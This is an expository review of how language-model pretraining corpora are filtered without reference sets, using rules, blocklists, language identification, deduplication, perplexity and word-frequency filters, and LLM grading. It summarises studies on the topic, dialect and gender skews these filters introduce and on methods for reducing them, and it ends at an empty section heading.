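Developers can filter web text without a reference set by applying fixed rules, blocking certain words, removing duplicates, or discarding pages unlike the rest of the crawl. Each of these filters still relies on some idea of an acceptable page, but that idea comes from a threshold, a word list or the crawl itself instead of a set of examples.

### Fixed rules

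The most widely copied rules come from Gopher, a DeepMind language model described in *Scaling Language Models* (2021). The team did not train a classifier on text such as Wikipedia or pages linked from Reddit because they feared that this could favour a certain demographic or "erase certain dialects or sociolects" (a sociolect is the variety of a language that a social group uses). *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced C4, whose rules work partly line by line.

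The table gives the main rules of both, with invented examples of text that would fail.

| Corpus | Rule | Text that fails |
|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 50 to 100,000 words | A haiku |
| Gopher | Average word length of 3 to 10 characters | A list of long web addresses |
| Gopher | No more than one hash sign or ellipsis per ten words | A post made up mostly of hashtags |
| Gopher | No more than 90% of lines start with a bullet point | A bare packing list |
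| Gopher | No more than 30% of lines end in an ellipsis | A page of article previews |
| Gopher | At least 80% of words contain a letter | A table of football results |
| Gopher | At least two of "the", "be", "to", "of", "and", "that", "have", "with" | A list of product names |
| C4 | Keep only lines that end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark | The ingredients of a recipe, and much verse |
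| C4 | Keep only lines of three or more words | Menu buttons |
| C4 | At least five sentences per page | A short announcement |
| C4 | No curly brackets | A programming tutorial |
| C4 | Remove lines that contain "Javascript" | Warnings to switch it on, but also lessons on how to use it |
| C4 | No word from a blocklist | Pornography, but also some advice on sexual health |

Gopher also has 13 limits on repetition. A page fails, for example, if more than 30% of its lines are duplicates or if repeated ten-word sequences make up more than 10% of its characters. A 24-line song whose four-line chorus appears three times has at least eight duplicate lines, or 33%, so it fails.

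Later pipelines kept many of these rules. *FLUX* (2026) describes one that still uses Gopher's limits on length, symbols and required words. *DeGenTWeb* (2026), a study of machine-written websites, stopped using C4's punctuation rule to reject pages because it removed many valid texts. Rules can also be hard to copy exactly. One rule for RefinedWeb, a corpus from 2023, removes lines that are "mainly" in capitals, but Albalak and colleagues point out that its paper gives no threshold.

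Rules discard much of the text in pipelines that end with a classifier. Mohri and colleagues found that Gopher's repetition rules alone kept 45% of the tokens in a raw sample of Common Crawl. RefinedWeb's full set of filters, which includes one for English, kept 13%. DCLM's deduplication and classifier then reduced this to 2.1%.

These rules affect some subjects more than others, even though they do not compare pages with a reference set. *AboutMe* applied Gopher's rules to its sample of websites whose owners describe themselves. The rules removed 47% of pages from fashion sites, 42% from furniture and jewellery sites and 40% from online shops, but only 19% from legal sites. About 28% of all pages failed, so filtering would cut fashion's share of the pages by about a quarter and raise law's by about an eighth. FineWeb-Edu's filter had a much larger effect, cutting fashion and beauty to an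 eighth of its former share, though the two studies used different categories and pools of pages.

The researchers read some of the pages from the heavily filtered topics. Many were lists of product names or specifications, and the original pages had probably relied on pictures. Missing pictures may also explain the results for occupations, where the rules removed 42% of jewellery designers' pages and 38% of illustrators', but only 16% of counsellors'. Some of this loss is harmless, because a language model learns little from a list of product names without the pictures.

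Gopher's rules removed 25.9% of individuals' pages and 28.3% of organisations'. They removed the same share of personal blogs as of legal sites, 19%, even though classifiers with Reddit or GPT-3's mix as the reference set placed an unusually large share of personal blogs in the bottom tenth. The rules evidently favour continuous prose, whether or not it resembles news or an encyclopedia. Removal rates varied less by region than by topic. The rules removed 31% of pages from Eastern Asia and 30% from Southern Asia, compared with 26% from Northern Europe and Northern America.

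*Scaling Language Models* also reports that four of the six websites that supplied the most text to Gopher's web corpus were academic or scientific, although Gopher's developers had not aimed for this. The paper does not list the top websites in the unfiltered crawl, so the filtering rules may not be the cause.

### Word blocklists

C4's blocklist removes a whole page if it contains a single listed word. The list was originally meant to keep rude words out of a search engine's suggestions. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without the list to see what it removed. It removed 8% of the pages (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of the tokens, because the removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the rest about 430.

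A blocklist will tend to remove long pages even if their language is no ruder than average. If each word has a chance $q$ of being on the list, a page of $n$ words survives with probability

$$P(\text{keep})=(1-q)^n.$$

With one listed word in every 10,000, a 400-word page has a 96% chance of surviving and a 1,400-word page has an 87% chance.

Dodge and colleagues sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were mostly sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. They also searched for 22 kinds of terms for gender, sexual orientation, race and religion, and found that pages mentioning a sexual orientation were the most likely to be removed. They then read 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". Most pages in this small sample were the kind that the list was meant to catch, but 22% of those with "lesbian"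 and 36% of those with "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual. Several discussed same-sex marriage or relationships.

The differences by dialect were larger. A model trained on tweets assigned each page to the variety of English it most resembled. The blocklist removed 42% of the pages assigned to African American English, 32% of those assigned to Hispanic-aligned English, and 6.2% of those assigned to White-aligned English. One reason may be that the list includes a slur that many Black speakers use among themselves without offence.

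These labels are as unreliable as those in Deas and colleagues' audit, which also came from a classifier trained on tweets and were applied to some song lyrics. Explicit lyrics may therefore account for part of the 42%. The blocklist is only a small part of why such pages are rare in C4. They make up 0.07% of the finished corpus, and the removal rates imply that they would make up about 0.11% without the blocklist.

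Dodge and colleagues recommend against blocklists. Gopher's developers cited the study as their reason for avoiding word lists and removed explicit pages with Google's SafeSearch instead. RefinedWeb's developers blocked web addresses instead of words, and found that common address lists wrongly included popular blogging platforms. But *MAP-Neo* (2024), a report on an open bilingual model, still describes a word list for English text that covers politics as well as pornography and violence. Such a list could directly remove political argument from both sides, though not necessarily equally, since one side might use the listed words more often.

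### Filters meant to reduce harm

Stranisci and Hardmeier, whose tests of GPT-3-style classifiers are described above, mainly studied filters for harmful text. They first read 55 technical reports on language models and sorted the filtering methods into eight kinds, including word lists, blocked web addresses, toxicity classifiers and human review. They found that developers disclose less than they used to. The reports on GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3 and seven other models or model families don't mention filtering harmful text, though the developers may still have done it.

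They then tested two word lists and three toxicity classifiers on sentences that name people with a Wikidata entry. The table gives the percentage of mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 4.2 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| HateBase word list | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Perspective API | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
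| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| profanity-check | 0.89 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Women usually lost more mentions than men of the same origin, the opposite of the pattern with the quality classifiers. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that filters for harm systematically make women's under-representation worse, but the effect is tiny. Even C4's list, the strictest of the five, would lower women's share of all mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%. Most of the imbalance existed before filtering. Part of the change is also intended, since pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions were removed.

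The filters also differ in what they flag as harmful. Profanity-check flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier flagged. The matches from the HateBase list were mostly terms connected with racism or misogyny, but one of the five most common was "married to", which presumably appears in many ordinary biographies.

### Language identification

Most pipelines for English corpora use a language classifier early on. This classifier may itself have a reference set, although developers tend to treat language identification as a technical step. CCNet's fastText classifier, which RefinedWeb also used, learned to recognise 176 languages from character sequences in Wikipedia. A page therefore gets a high score for English if its spelling and vocabulary resemble those of English Wikipedia.

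*AboutMe* compared four language classifiers and found that several of them gave low scores to English pages from Asia. With CLD2, which the Pile's developers used, a page from Eastern Asia was 2.4 times as likely to be removed as one from Northern Europe. The cut-off removed only about 5% of pages overall, so the difference is a few percentage points. But the study covered only pages that had already scored above 0.5 with fastText, so it may have missed the worst-affected pages.

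The study gives several reasons for the low scores. Some classifiers mistake English for another language when it contains many names of products, people or places outside the English-speaking world. Other pages do mix languages, for instance by giving the same text in English and Chinese. Topic also lowers the scores, because 29% of the Eastern Asian sites belonged to a group about product quality and equipment that scored badly everywhere. Asia still had the lowest scores of any continent after the researchers controlled for topic and length.

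Developers usually score a page as a whole, so a bilingual page can fail even if half of it is good English. Scoring each paragraph separately would let them keep that half.

C4's developers kept only pages that a classifier called langdetect rated at least 99% likely to be in English. For every 1,000 C4 pages on servers in the United States, Dodge and colleagues found 34 on servers in India and at most one in each of Pakistan, Nigeria and the Philippines. These countries all have tens of millions of English speakers. However, many websites use servers abroad, and the study doesn't include counts for the crawl before filtering, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the gap is due to the language classifier.

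### Deduplication and the case for avoiding classifiers

Deduplication removes repeated text. Exact copies are easy to find, and near-copies require a measure of overlap. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of word sequences in two pages, their Jaccard similarity is

$$J(A,B)=\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}.$$

Gopher's developers compared sequences of 13 words and deleted one page at random from any pair with a similarity above 0.8. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) also removed passages of more than 50 tokens that appeared word for word elsewhere. These steps remove pages that the crawler saved twice, plagiarised articles, licences, disclaimers, and advertising text that differs only in a name.

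The deduplication formula does not depend on subject or style, so any skew comes from which texts people copy. News agency stories, song lyrics and scripture probably lose more text than personal essays do. None of the studies covered here measured this, but the spread of topics in CuraWeb's pipeline barely changed during deduplication. FineWeb's developers found with their 2013 snapshot that uniqueness is not a sign of quality.

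RefinedWeb's developers wanted "neutral filtering", so they relied on rules and strict deduplication. They used machine learning only for language identification because they worried that a learned quality filter would introduce undesirable biases. Early versions of Dolma also had no quality classifier, presumably for similar reasons. Dolma's developers took their rules from C4 and Gopher, and added deduplication and classifiers for language and toxic comments.

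In 2023, avoiding quality classifiers seemed to do little harm to model accuracy. The table gives average benchmark accuracy for models trained on text from each stage of RefinedWeb's pipeline and for models trained on two other corpora.

| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Extracted English text | 52.7% | 57.4% |
| After the rules | 54.3% | 58.2% |
| After deduplication (RefinedWeb) | 56.2% | 59.8% |
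| C4 | 55.7% | 59.6% |
| The Pile | 53.4% | 57.9% |

Deduplication helped slightly more than the rules did. RefinedWeb also outperformed the Pile, which combines filtered web pages with books, papers and other selected sources. But RefinedWeb is not fully neutral. Its language classifier was trained to recognize English using Wikipedia, and most of its rules come from Gopher, whose filters remove fashion pages more than twice as often as legal ones.

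### Perplexity from chosen text

A perplexity filter has a reference set if its language model was trained on text chosen as good, as CCNet's model was trained on Wikipedia. *AboutMe* found that this filter behaves much like a language classifier. Across topics, its average scores correlated at 0.86 with fastText's scores for English and at 0.38 with those of a quality classifier trained on Wikipedia. This may be because the perplexity model and the fastText classifier both learn only what Wikipedia looks like, whereas the quality classifier learns how Wikipedia differs from crawled web text.

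Kim, Ha and colleagues (2025) showed in *Rethinking KenLM* that changing the text a perplexity model is trained on changes which pages the filter keeps. From 211 million web pages, they selected the 30% with the lowest perplexity under each model. They then counted how many of the pages scored 2.5 or above by FineWeb-Edu's classifier were in each selection. The selection made with a model trained on Wikipedia included 55% of these high-scoring pages, and the one made with a model trained on research papers and textbooks included 71%. A random 30% of the pages would include about 30% of them.

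They also trained a "bad" model on tweets and spam, and combined it with the model trained on papers and textbooks. With each perplexity standardised to $z$, the combined score is

$$0.7\,z_{\text{good}}-0.3\,z_{\text{bad}},$$

and low scores count as good. This found 82% of the pages. The result shows only that the combined filter agrees better with FineWeb-Edu's classifier, since the team trained no language models on the filtered text. It would be surprising if a filter built from textbooks did not agree with one that rewards educational pages.

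Adding a "bad" model also introduces a skew, because a page now loses points for resembling a tweet. One of the pages that only the combined filter removed is a chatty anecdote about a girl called Sydney. The team describes such "communication-style" text as generally unsuitable for training. That is a judgement about style, and filtering on it would most disadvantage people who usually write informally.

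### What is typical of the pool

A perplexity filter needs no reference set if its model is trained on a sample of the pool. It then discards the pages whose perplexity is furthest from the median in either direction. Very high perplexity may come from gibberish, and very low perplexity from endless repetition. *Scaling Language Models* warns that such repetition can score well under a filter that simply favors probable text. Because the standard is whatever is common in the pool, the filter may discard unusual pages whether they are good or bad.

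Seo, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Prior-Based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, replaced the language model with word frequencies. Their filter first counts how often each token $x$ occurs in the pool, which gives its overall probability $p(x)$. For each document $d$ it then calculates two numbers:

$$\mu_d=\operatorname{mean}_{x\in d}\,\log p(x),\qquad \sigma_d=\operatorname{std}_{x\in d}\,p(x).$$

This filter measures the average frequency of each document's tokens and how much those frequencies vary. It discards the documents furthest from the median on either measure until the corpus is the desired size. This works because ordinary sentences mix very common words, such as "the" and "is", with rarer ones, such as "president", in fairly stable proportions. A page of blank lines has a very high average because the line break is one of the most common tokens, and a page in a language that is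 rare in the pool has a very low one. A list of nouns can have a normal average, but its token frequencies vary too little, so the filter discards it on the second measure.

The filter took 15 minutes to process 6 billion tokens, compared with 216 hours of GPU time for the perplexity filter. It needs no examples and has no built-in preference for news or encyclopedias, but it favors whatever kind of text is most common in the corpus. When Seo and colleagues added Chinese text equal to 1% of an English corpus, the filter treated nearly all of it as noise. Once the Chinese text reached about 20%, the filter removed it no more often than random selection would. They consider this an advantage, because a model can't learn a language from a handful of pages. But whether the filter keeps a Chinese page depends on how many others are in the corpus, so it can shrink an already small minority. Seo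 and colleagues acknowledge that removing outliers can also discard valuable text, such as technical papers full of rare terms.

The study compared five ways of selecting half of a 6-billion-token sample of Dolma, using models with 1.5 billion parameters. In the table, 0 means random guessing and 100 means a perfect score. The average covers five kinds of ability, including solving symbolic problems.

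| Filter | Reference set | Average | Symbolic problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random selection | None | 5.8 | 13.2 |
| fastText classifier | Wikipedia and books | 7.1 | 11.9 |
| DSIR | Wikipedia and books | 7.6 | 12.7 |
| Perplexity | None | 8.2 | 7.9 |
| Word frequencies | None | 9.2 | 11.1 |

The two filters without a reference set had the best average scores. The perplexity filter did worst on symbolic problems, which fits the idea that it removes code and formulas because they are unlike most of the pool. However, all the scores are close to what guessing would produce, and nearly two thirds of the word-frequency filter's gain over random selection came from commonsense reasoning.

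### Grades from a language model

An LLM annotator can also grade pages without example texts. FineWeb-Edu grades pages for educational value. QuRating, a 2024 method, has a language model choose the better of two texts on qualities such as writing style and educational value.

Written criteria can catch faults that fixed rules miss. In *CuraWeb*, Li and colleagues point out that rules can't reliably identify an incoherent story, a contradictory argument or a passage that stops halfway. They scored pages for writing, coherence, completeness and safety, and removed any page that fell below the threshold on one or more of them. This reduced their collection from 34.2 billion documents to 23.2 billion.

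A filter based on written criteria probably still depends on a reference set. Criteria that reward textbook chapters describe the preferred text instead of supplying examples, and the annotator model fills in the rest from its own training. In the small human check of FineWeb-Edu's criteria, people gave lower grades than Llama did, so graders can interpret the same criteria differently. Written criteria have the advantage that anyone can read and revise them, but they don't guarantee the intended result. FineWeb-Edu's developers tried not to favour technical pages, yet the share of academic writing still rose.

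The amount of skew seems to depend on the criteria. A page on any subject can be coherent and complete, but few pages about fashion will be educational, which fits the changes in topic spread measured in CuraWeb's pipeline. Criteria for good writing could still lower the scores of text written in dialect if the annotator treats standard English as correct, and the topic measurements would not show this.

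### Benchmark results in 2025 and 2026

The DCLM experiments showed that, for a fixed amount of training, classifiers with a well-chosen reference set still beat rules. *Blu-WERP (Web Extraction and Refinement Pipeline)* (2025), reviewing this work, also notes that Nemotron-CC's developers could stop applying rules to pages their classifiers had already selected, with no drop in benchmark results.

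Seo and colleagues' results seem to contradict this, but the classifier in their table used Wikipedia and books as its reference set. In DCLM's comparison, the Wikipedia filter scored below RefinedWeb. The 2026 results therefore suggest that filters without a reference set can beat those with a poor one. They don't show that word frequencies would beat DCLM's classifier.

Seo and colleagues trained a classifier on DCLM's reference set to see which texts it scored highest and lowest. It gave 0% to a readable news story about fashion companies helping hospitals during the pandemic and 100% to a jumble of computer code for recognising dates. The team suspects that news scores badly because the reference set consists mostly of questions and answers. These are extreme cases, but they are consistent with the drop in news articles that Wettig and colleagues measured under DCLM's filter.

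The benchmarks may also overstate how well classifiers work. Among the four classifiers that Godey and colleagues tested, the ones that make training more efficient also rank exam questions higher.

If Mohri and colleagues are right, developers with enough computing power could skip filtering, and the only remaining bias would be the skew of the crawl itself. But the amount of training required grows faster than the pool of text. A one-billion-parameter model trained on unfiltered text overtook one trained on RefinedWeb-style text after about one pass over a pool of 670 million tokens, but it needed about ten passes over a pool of 10 billion. An 80-million-parameter model never caught up on the larger pool.

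Unfiltered text may contain more falsehoods than filtered text. Mohri and colleagues had GPT-5 mini check crawled documents that shared keywords with exam questions in four subjects. Documents that supported the correct answer outnumbered those that contradicted it by at least 12 to 1 in every subject. Most documents did neither, and the check covered only academic facts, so it provides little evidence about rumours or political claims.

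### Skew by type of filter

The table summarises what these studies found about each type of filter and includes classifiers for comparison. "Not measured" means that none of the studies tested for that kind of skew. The studies provide the least evidence about viewpoint skew.

| Filter | Topic | Style | Dialect or variety of English | Viewpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | Against fashion and shopping, for law | Against lists, short pages and repetition | Slightly against English pages from Asia; dialect not measured | Not measured |
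| Word blocklists | Against sexual content, with some health, law and politics | Against long pages | Strongly against pages labelled African American or Hispanic-aligned, but the labels are unreliable | Not measured, though some lists include political words |
| Language identification | Against product pages | Against pages that mix languages | Against English pages from Asia | Not measured |
| Deduplication | Little change in the spread of topics in one pipeline | Against templates and standard notices | Not measured | Not measured |
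| Perplexity, model trained on Wikipedia | For law, research and religion | For wording like Wikipedia's, by design | Little evidence; only a weak link between a country's scores and its GDP | Not measured |
| Perplexity, model trained on the pool | Probably against code and mathematics | Against whatever is unusual in the pool | Not measured | Not measured |
| Word frequencies | Possibly against technical text | Against lists without sentences | Against languages that are rare in the pool | Not measured |
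| LLM grades for educational value | For science, health and history, against entertainment and fashion | For encyclopedic presentation | Very few pages labelled African American survive, but the labels are unreliable | Not measured |
| Classifier with a reference set | Depends on the set, often for news, science or games | Depends on the set; GPT-3's filter marks down "I" and "you" | Most filters tested score pages labelled African American lower, but the labels are unreliable | Lower scores for school newspapers in Republican counties, cause unclear |

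## Methods for limiting the skew of a similarity filter

Similarity filters can raise benchmark scores so much that most developers will probably keep using them. Developers can limit the skew by changing how they apply the quality score or by correcting the corpus afterwards, but most studies of these methods report only benchmark scores.

### Sampling instead of a hard cut-off

A hard cut-off can turn a modest difference in average score into a large difference in keep rate. Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, replaced it with a random draw. (Wettig later led the WebOrganizer study too.) They had GPT-3.5 compare 250,000 pairs of texts on each of four criteria: writing style, facts and trivia, educational value, and the expertise a reader needs. A smaller model then learned to give each text a rating $s$, such that the chance of text B beating text A depends only on $s_B-s_A$.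 They rescaled the ratings to a standard deviation of 1 and drew documents without replacement, with probability

$$p(d_i)\propto\exp\left(\frac{s_i}{\tau}\right).$$

The number $\tau$ is called the temperature. Near zero, the draw takes only the highest-rated documents, and at very high values the ratings have almost no effect. A page one standard deviation above the average rating is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as a page one standard deviation below it at $\tau=2$, and 7.4 times as likely at $\tau=1$. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a cut-off that kept the top tenth would keep neither page.

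The formula works with any score. If $s$ is the logarithm of a density ratio, a temperature of $\tau=1$ gives importance resampling, and a higher temperature keeps the selection closer to the pool.

This is one of the few methods whose skew has been measured directly. The team selected 10% of the *AboutMe* websites by each criterion, once with a hard cut-off and once at $\tau=2$. The table shows the percentage of pages kept for some of the most affected groups when the criterion was required expertise; with no skew, every figure would be 10.

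| Group | Hard cut-off | Draw at $\tau=2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral fellows | 66 | 22 |
| Research associates | 60 | 21 |
| Research and university sites | 47 | 18 |
| Online stores | 2 | 7 |
| Event sites | 2 | 7 |
| Florists | 1 | 7 |
| People who call themselves "momma" | 1 | 6 |

The draw favours the same groups as the cut-off, but much less strongly. Postdoctoral fellows' pages were 66 times as likely to survive as florists' pages under the cut-off, and about three times as likely under the draw.

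The smaller skew did not lower benchmark scores. Wettig and colleagues trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens from each selection and averaged their accuracy over ten tasks. Random selection scored 44.9. Selecting by educational value scored 46.7 with both the draw and the cut-off, but the draw improved on random selection in all ten tasks, while the cut-off did worse than random on three. When selecting by required expertise, the draw scored 46.0 and the cut-off 43.9. Perplexity on held-out text from the pool was 8.96 with random selection, 8.91 with the draw on educational value, and 10.59 with the cut-off on educational value.

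A higher temperature weakens the score's whole effect on selection, including how strongly it favours readable text over junk, so the method works best on a pool that is already fairly clean. It also can't correct errors in the ratings. Some pages got high ratings for educational value because they were about schools, even though they taught nothing. English Wikipedia articles got higher ratings than those in other languages, although GPT-3.5 was instructed to ignore the language.

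### Selecting for variety

Another approach is to choose documents that differ from those already selected. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* introduces a fast way to do this. An embedding model turns each document into a vector of length 1. The method splits the corpus into batches of about a thousand documents and picks a few from each batch at random. It then gives every remaining document in the batch a leverage score, which measures how much the document would add to the range of the selection. It takes the highest-scoring documents, recalculates the scores, and repeats until it has enough.

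The score comes from finding the main directions along which the selected vectors vary. If $\sigma_i^2$ is the share of the selected text that lies along direction $i$, and $\tilde z_i^2$ is the share of the new document that does, the score is

$$\ell(z)=\sum_i\frac{\tilde z_i^2}{\sigma_i^2+\lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A document that lies entirely along a direction with 75% of the selected text scores about 1.3. One along a direction with 1% scores about 100. On one Common Crawl snapshot, this took 3 hours, compared with 217 for an earlier method that also selects for variety.

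The method does increase variety in the embedding space, which the researchers measured with the Vendi score, an estimate of how many distinct kinds of text a collection contains. Leverage sampling scored 204 and random selection 168. DCLM's classifier scored 179, so by this measure its selection was also more varied than a random one, although the paper argues that quality filters cause a collapse in diversity.

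The paper's main criticism of DCLM's classifier is that it selects too little code. Several methods each selected 40% of about 30 million web documents, and a simple detector counted the code-related documents in each selection. Models with 1.1 billion parameters were also trained on 60 billion tokens, 70% from one of the web selections and 30% from a collection of source code. The last column gives the average number of bits each model needs to encode a byte of code in a set of programming tests, so lower is better.

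| Web selection | Code-related documents | Bits per byte of code |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage sampling | 1,879 | 0.625 |
| DCLM classifier | 1,544 | 0.637 |
| NemoCurator classifier | 1,378 | 0.638 |
| Random | 1,003 | 0.645 |
| QuRating model | 837 | 0.640 |
| Dolma 3 classifier | 712 | 0.656 |

DCLM's classifier raised the share of code in the web pages it kept. It selected 54% more code documents than random selection, though 18% fewer than leverage sampling. The increase may come from OpenHermes, a part of its reference set that is about 18% code. The classifiers from QuRating and Dolma 3 reduced the share of code. The code counts are all tiny for a selection of 12 million documents, so the detector probably identified only the clearest cases.

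Leverage sampling scored lower than DCLM's quality classifier on seven tests of language and everyday reasoning. Models trained only on web text averaged 47.7 with random selection, 48.9 with leverage sampling and 50.2 with the classifier. The researchers therefore combined the two methods, using the classifier for web text and leverage sampling for source code. Compared with the same web text and randomly chosen code, this lowered bits per byte on code from 0.663 to 0.637 and raised the reasoning average from 50.5 to 51.5. When they kept 40% of the source code instead of 50%, half of the improvement on code disappeared and the reasoning average fell to 50.1. The gain on code is therefore more convincing than the gain in reasoning.

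Selecting code for variety does not change which web pages the quality filter keeps. It compensates for one suspected gap with text from another source, so developers can use it only when they know about the gap and have such a source. They can buy or collect more code, but no similar collection exists for personal pages by florists.

### Several classifiers at once

A developer can keep much more text by accepting pages that either FineWeb-Edu's or DCLM's classifier rates highly, because the two agree on so few pages. In Nemotron-CC, Su and colleagues gave each page the highest of its ranks from three classifiers. They tested this by training 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, 73% of them from the selected web text. They averaged scores over nine benchmarks other than MMLU.

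| Classifier | Share of tokens rated high-quality | Average | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 8% | 59.0 | 55.4 |
| DCLM | 11% | 58.4 | 56.0 |
| Trained on Mixtral's grades | 9% | 58.1 | 53.2 |
| Trained on Nemotron-4's grades | 14% | 58.0 | 54.9 |
| Last three combined | 25% | 59.4 | 56.4 |

The combination more than doubled the amount of text that DCLM's classifier rated highly, with no loss of accuracy. Its average score is higher than that of DCLM's classifier only because of one test, Social IQA, where the DCLM model scored close to chance. Without that test, DCLM's classifier is slightly ahead, so the gain is in the amount of text.

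Su and colleagues describe the larger selection as more diverse, but they did not measure its topics, styles or authors. The WebOrganizer figures suggest that combining filters would help with topics that only one of them removes heavily. FineWeb-Edu's filter kept about 3% of the text on games, while DCLM's kept over 20%, so a union of the two would keep at least that much. But both filters removed most of the text on fashion, keeping roughly 2% and 4% of it. Together they could keep at most about 6%, while keeping at least 15% of the pool as a whole, so fashion's share would still fall by more than half.

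Two of the three classifiers in Nemotron-CC's ensemble score educational value, so the ensemble is less varied than it may appear. The ensemble also takes the highest rank that any classifier gives a page, so an error by one classifier is enough to overrate it. If DCLM's classifier overrates exam questions, for example, the ensemble will too.

A developer can instead train one classifier on several reference sets. Turki and colleagues did this across languages, using a larger mixture of instructions, chatbot conversations and Wikipedia-based questions. Replacing a single-language classifier with the pooled one raised average accuracy from 37.5 to 38.6 in Spanish and from 41.9 to 42.4 in Chinese. They did not measure skew, and the Spanish gain is only slightly larger than the change from redrawing the reference examples. Unlike an ensemble, in which each classifier can admit pages by itself,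 a pooled classifier learns what distinguishes the mixture from the web, so a small reference set in the mixture may have little influence.

### Quotas and declared labels

Quotas control the skew in topic directly. The developer labels every page by topic, chooses what share $t_k$ of the corpus each topic $k$ should have, and fills that share with the topic's highest-scoring pages. If the topic makes up a share $p_k$ of the pool and the overall keep rate is $r$, its own keep rate has to be

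$$r_k=r\,\frac{t_k}{p_k}.$$

Setting $t_k=p_k$ gives every topic the same keep rate, so the filter ranks pages on fashion only against other pages on fashion. This removes the topic skew by construction, apart from labelling errors. In the WebOrganizer experiments, quotas chosen to suit two benchmarks also raised scores, but they replaced the filter's skew with a different one.

Topic quotas do not control which pages a filter selects within a topic. A classifier that scores textbooks highly will probably fill the fashion quota with histories of costume before it selects advice on what to wear. Adding quotas for format reduces this problem, but the WebOrganizer perplexity results suggest that much of a filter's effect comes from differences between pages of the same topic and format. A quota can also force a filter to keep junk. If only 5% of the text on a topic is readable and the quota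 keeps 15% of it, at least two thirds of the selected text will be unreadable.

Developers can apply the same idea to fixed rules. According to *CuraWeb*, a rule against pages with few letters, meant to catch garbled text, also removes pages full of formulas. Li and colleagues dropped five common rules, loosened three others, and exempted pages on mathematics, science and code from the rules. Their rules kept 87% of documents, compared with 33% for the conventional set. *Beam Model Technical Report* found that the usual rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in specialist subjects. The model's developers therefore used different filters for each subject, and no quality classifier for mathematics. These changes reduce the loss of technical text, but neither team reports whether they help other kinds of page that the rules penalise, such as lists and short announcements.

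*Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from the company Essential AI, went further by labeling every document in a corpus of 24 trillion tokens in 12 categories. The labels cover subject, using a scheme like a library's decimal system, along with page type, depth of reasoning, education level, technical correctness and damage from text extraction. A model with half a billion parameters, trained on a larger model's labels, assigned them. Labeling the 23.6 billion documents took about 90,000 hours of GPU time. Anyone who wants a chemistry corpus can write a database query that selects chemistry pages with substantial reasoning and excludes advertisements and product listings.

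Essential AI tested such queries by training partly trained models on a final 80 billion tokens of the selected text. On GSM8K's school maths problems, models scored 21% with text from a simple query for good mathematics pages, 26% with the best specialised maths corpus and 5% with DCLM's corpus. On code, science and medicine, the queries beat the best existing web corpora by 9 to 25%. These are all benchmark results, and the study doesn't compare the skew of a query with that of a classifier.

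Outsiders can read a query and see that it excludes product pages, whereas a classifier may exclude them without its developers noticing. But the labels still depend on a language model's judgement, and the categories limit what a curator can ask for. The education level category comes from FineWeb-Edu, for example, and no category records a page's dialect, its author's background or its viewpoint, so a curator can't set quotas for these.

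### Reweighting after filtering

A developer can also leave the filter unchanged and rebalance the data that remains. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes an early example from image generation. The company removed violent and sexual pictures from an image generator's training data and found that this changed how the generator depicted people. Given the prompt "a ceo", a model trained on unfiltered data produced more men than women, while one trained on the filtered data produced men almost exclusively.

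The filters used only the pictures, but each picture had a caption, so the team could compare word frequencies in the captions before and after filtering. "Woman" became 14% less frequent and "man" 6% less frequent. The team suspected that the original data contained more sexualised pictures of women than of men, and that the filters might also be biased.

Giving more weight in training to pictures from the groups a filter cut most heavily can correct the balance. Suppose half the pictures in a collection show cats and half show dogs, and a filter removes 50% of the cat pictures and 75% of the dog pictures. Dog pictures now make up a third of the collection. Counting each of them twice restores the original balance.

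Real data has no such neat groups, so OpenAI trained a classifier to tell whether a picture came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection, using equal numbers of each. The weight for picture $x$ is

$$w(x)=\frac{P(\text{unfiltered}\mid x)}{P(\text{filtered}\mid x)}.$$

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% probability of coming from the unfiltered collection, the picture gets a weight of 4. This weight is a density ratio, as in a quality filter, but it favours the kinds of pictures the filter removed. The team deliberately used a weak classifier that could recognise only broad categories, because a stronger one might have learned the filter's exact rule, which would not show which of the remaining pictures are under-represented.

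With these weights, the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" shrank to about 1%, and most of the other words the team checked improved too. A model retrained with the weights also behaved more like the unfiltered one on the examples where the team had noticed a bias. The weights did not address the imbalance in the original collection, which OpenAI described as a separate and harder problem.

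OpenAI also made the filters less strict for its next image generator, DALL·E 3. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training data and reduced the bias against generating images of women.

Nobody seems to have published the same correction for a text quality filter. Topic quotas come closest, but they need labels, while the reweighting classifier finds the affected categories without them. Reweighting should transfer to text if the classifier uses only broad features, such as a page's topic. If it also learned to recognise spam, it would give extra weight to any spam that had passed the filter.

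Text filters are also much stricter than the image filters were. Restoring fashion's share after FineWeb-Edu's filter, for example, would require a weight of about 8, so the model would in effect train on each remaining fashion page eight times. Su and colleagues cite evidence that repeated text becomes less useful after about four passes. The remaining pages would also be the ones most like a textbook, so reweighting can restore the amount of text on a subject but not the variety that the filter removed.

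### What developers could publish

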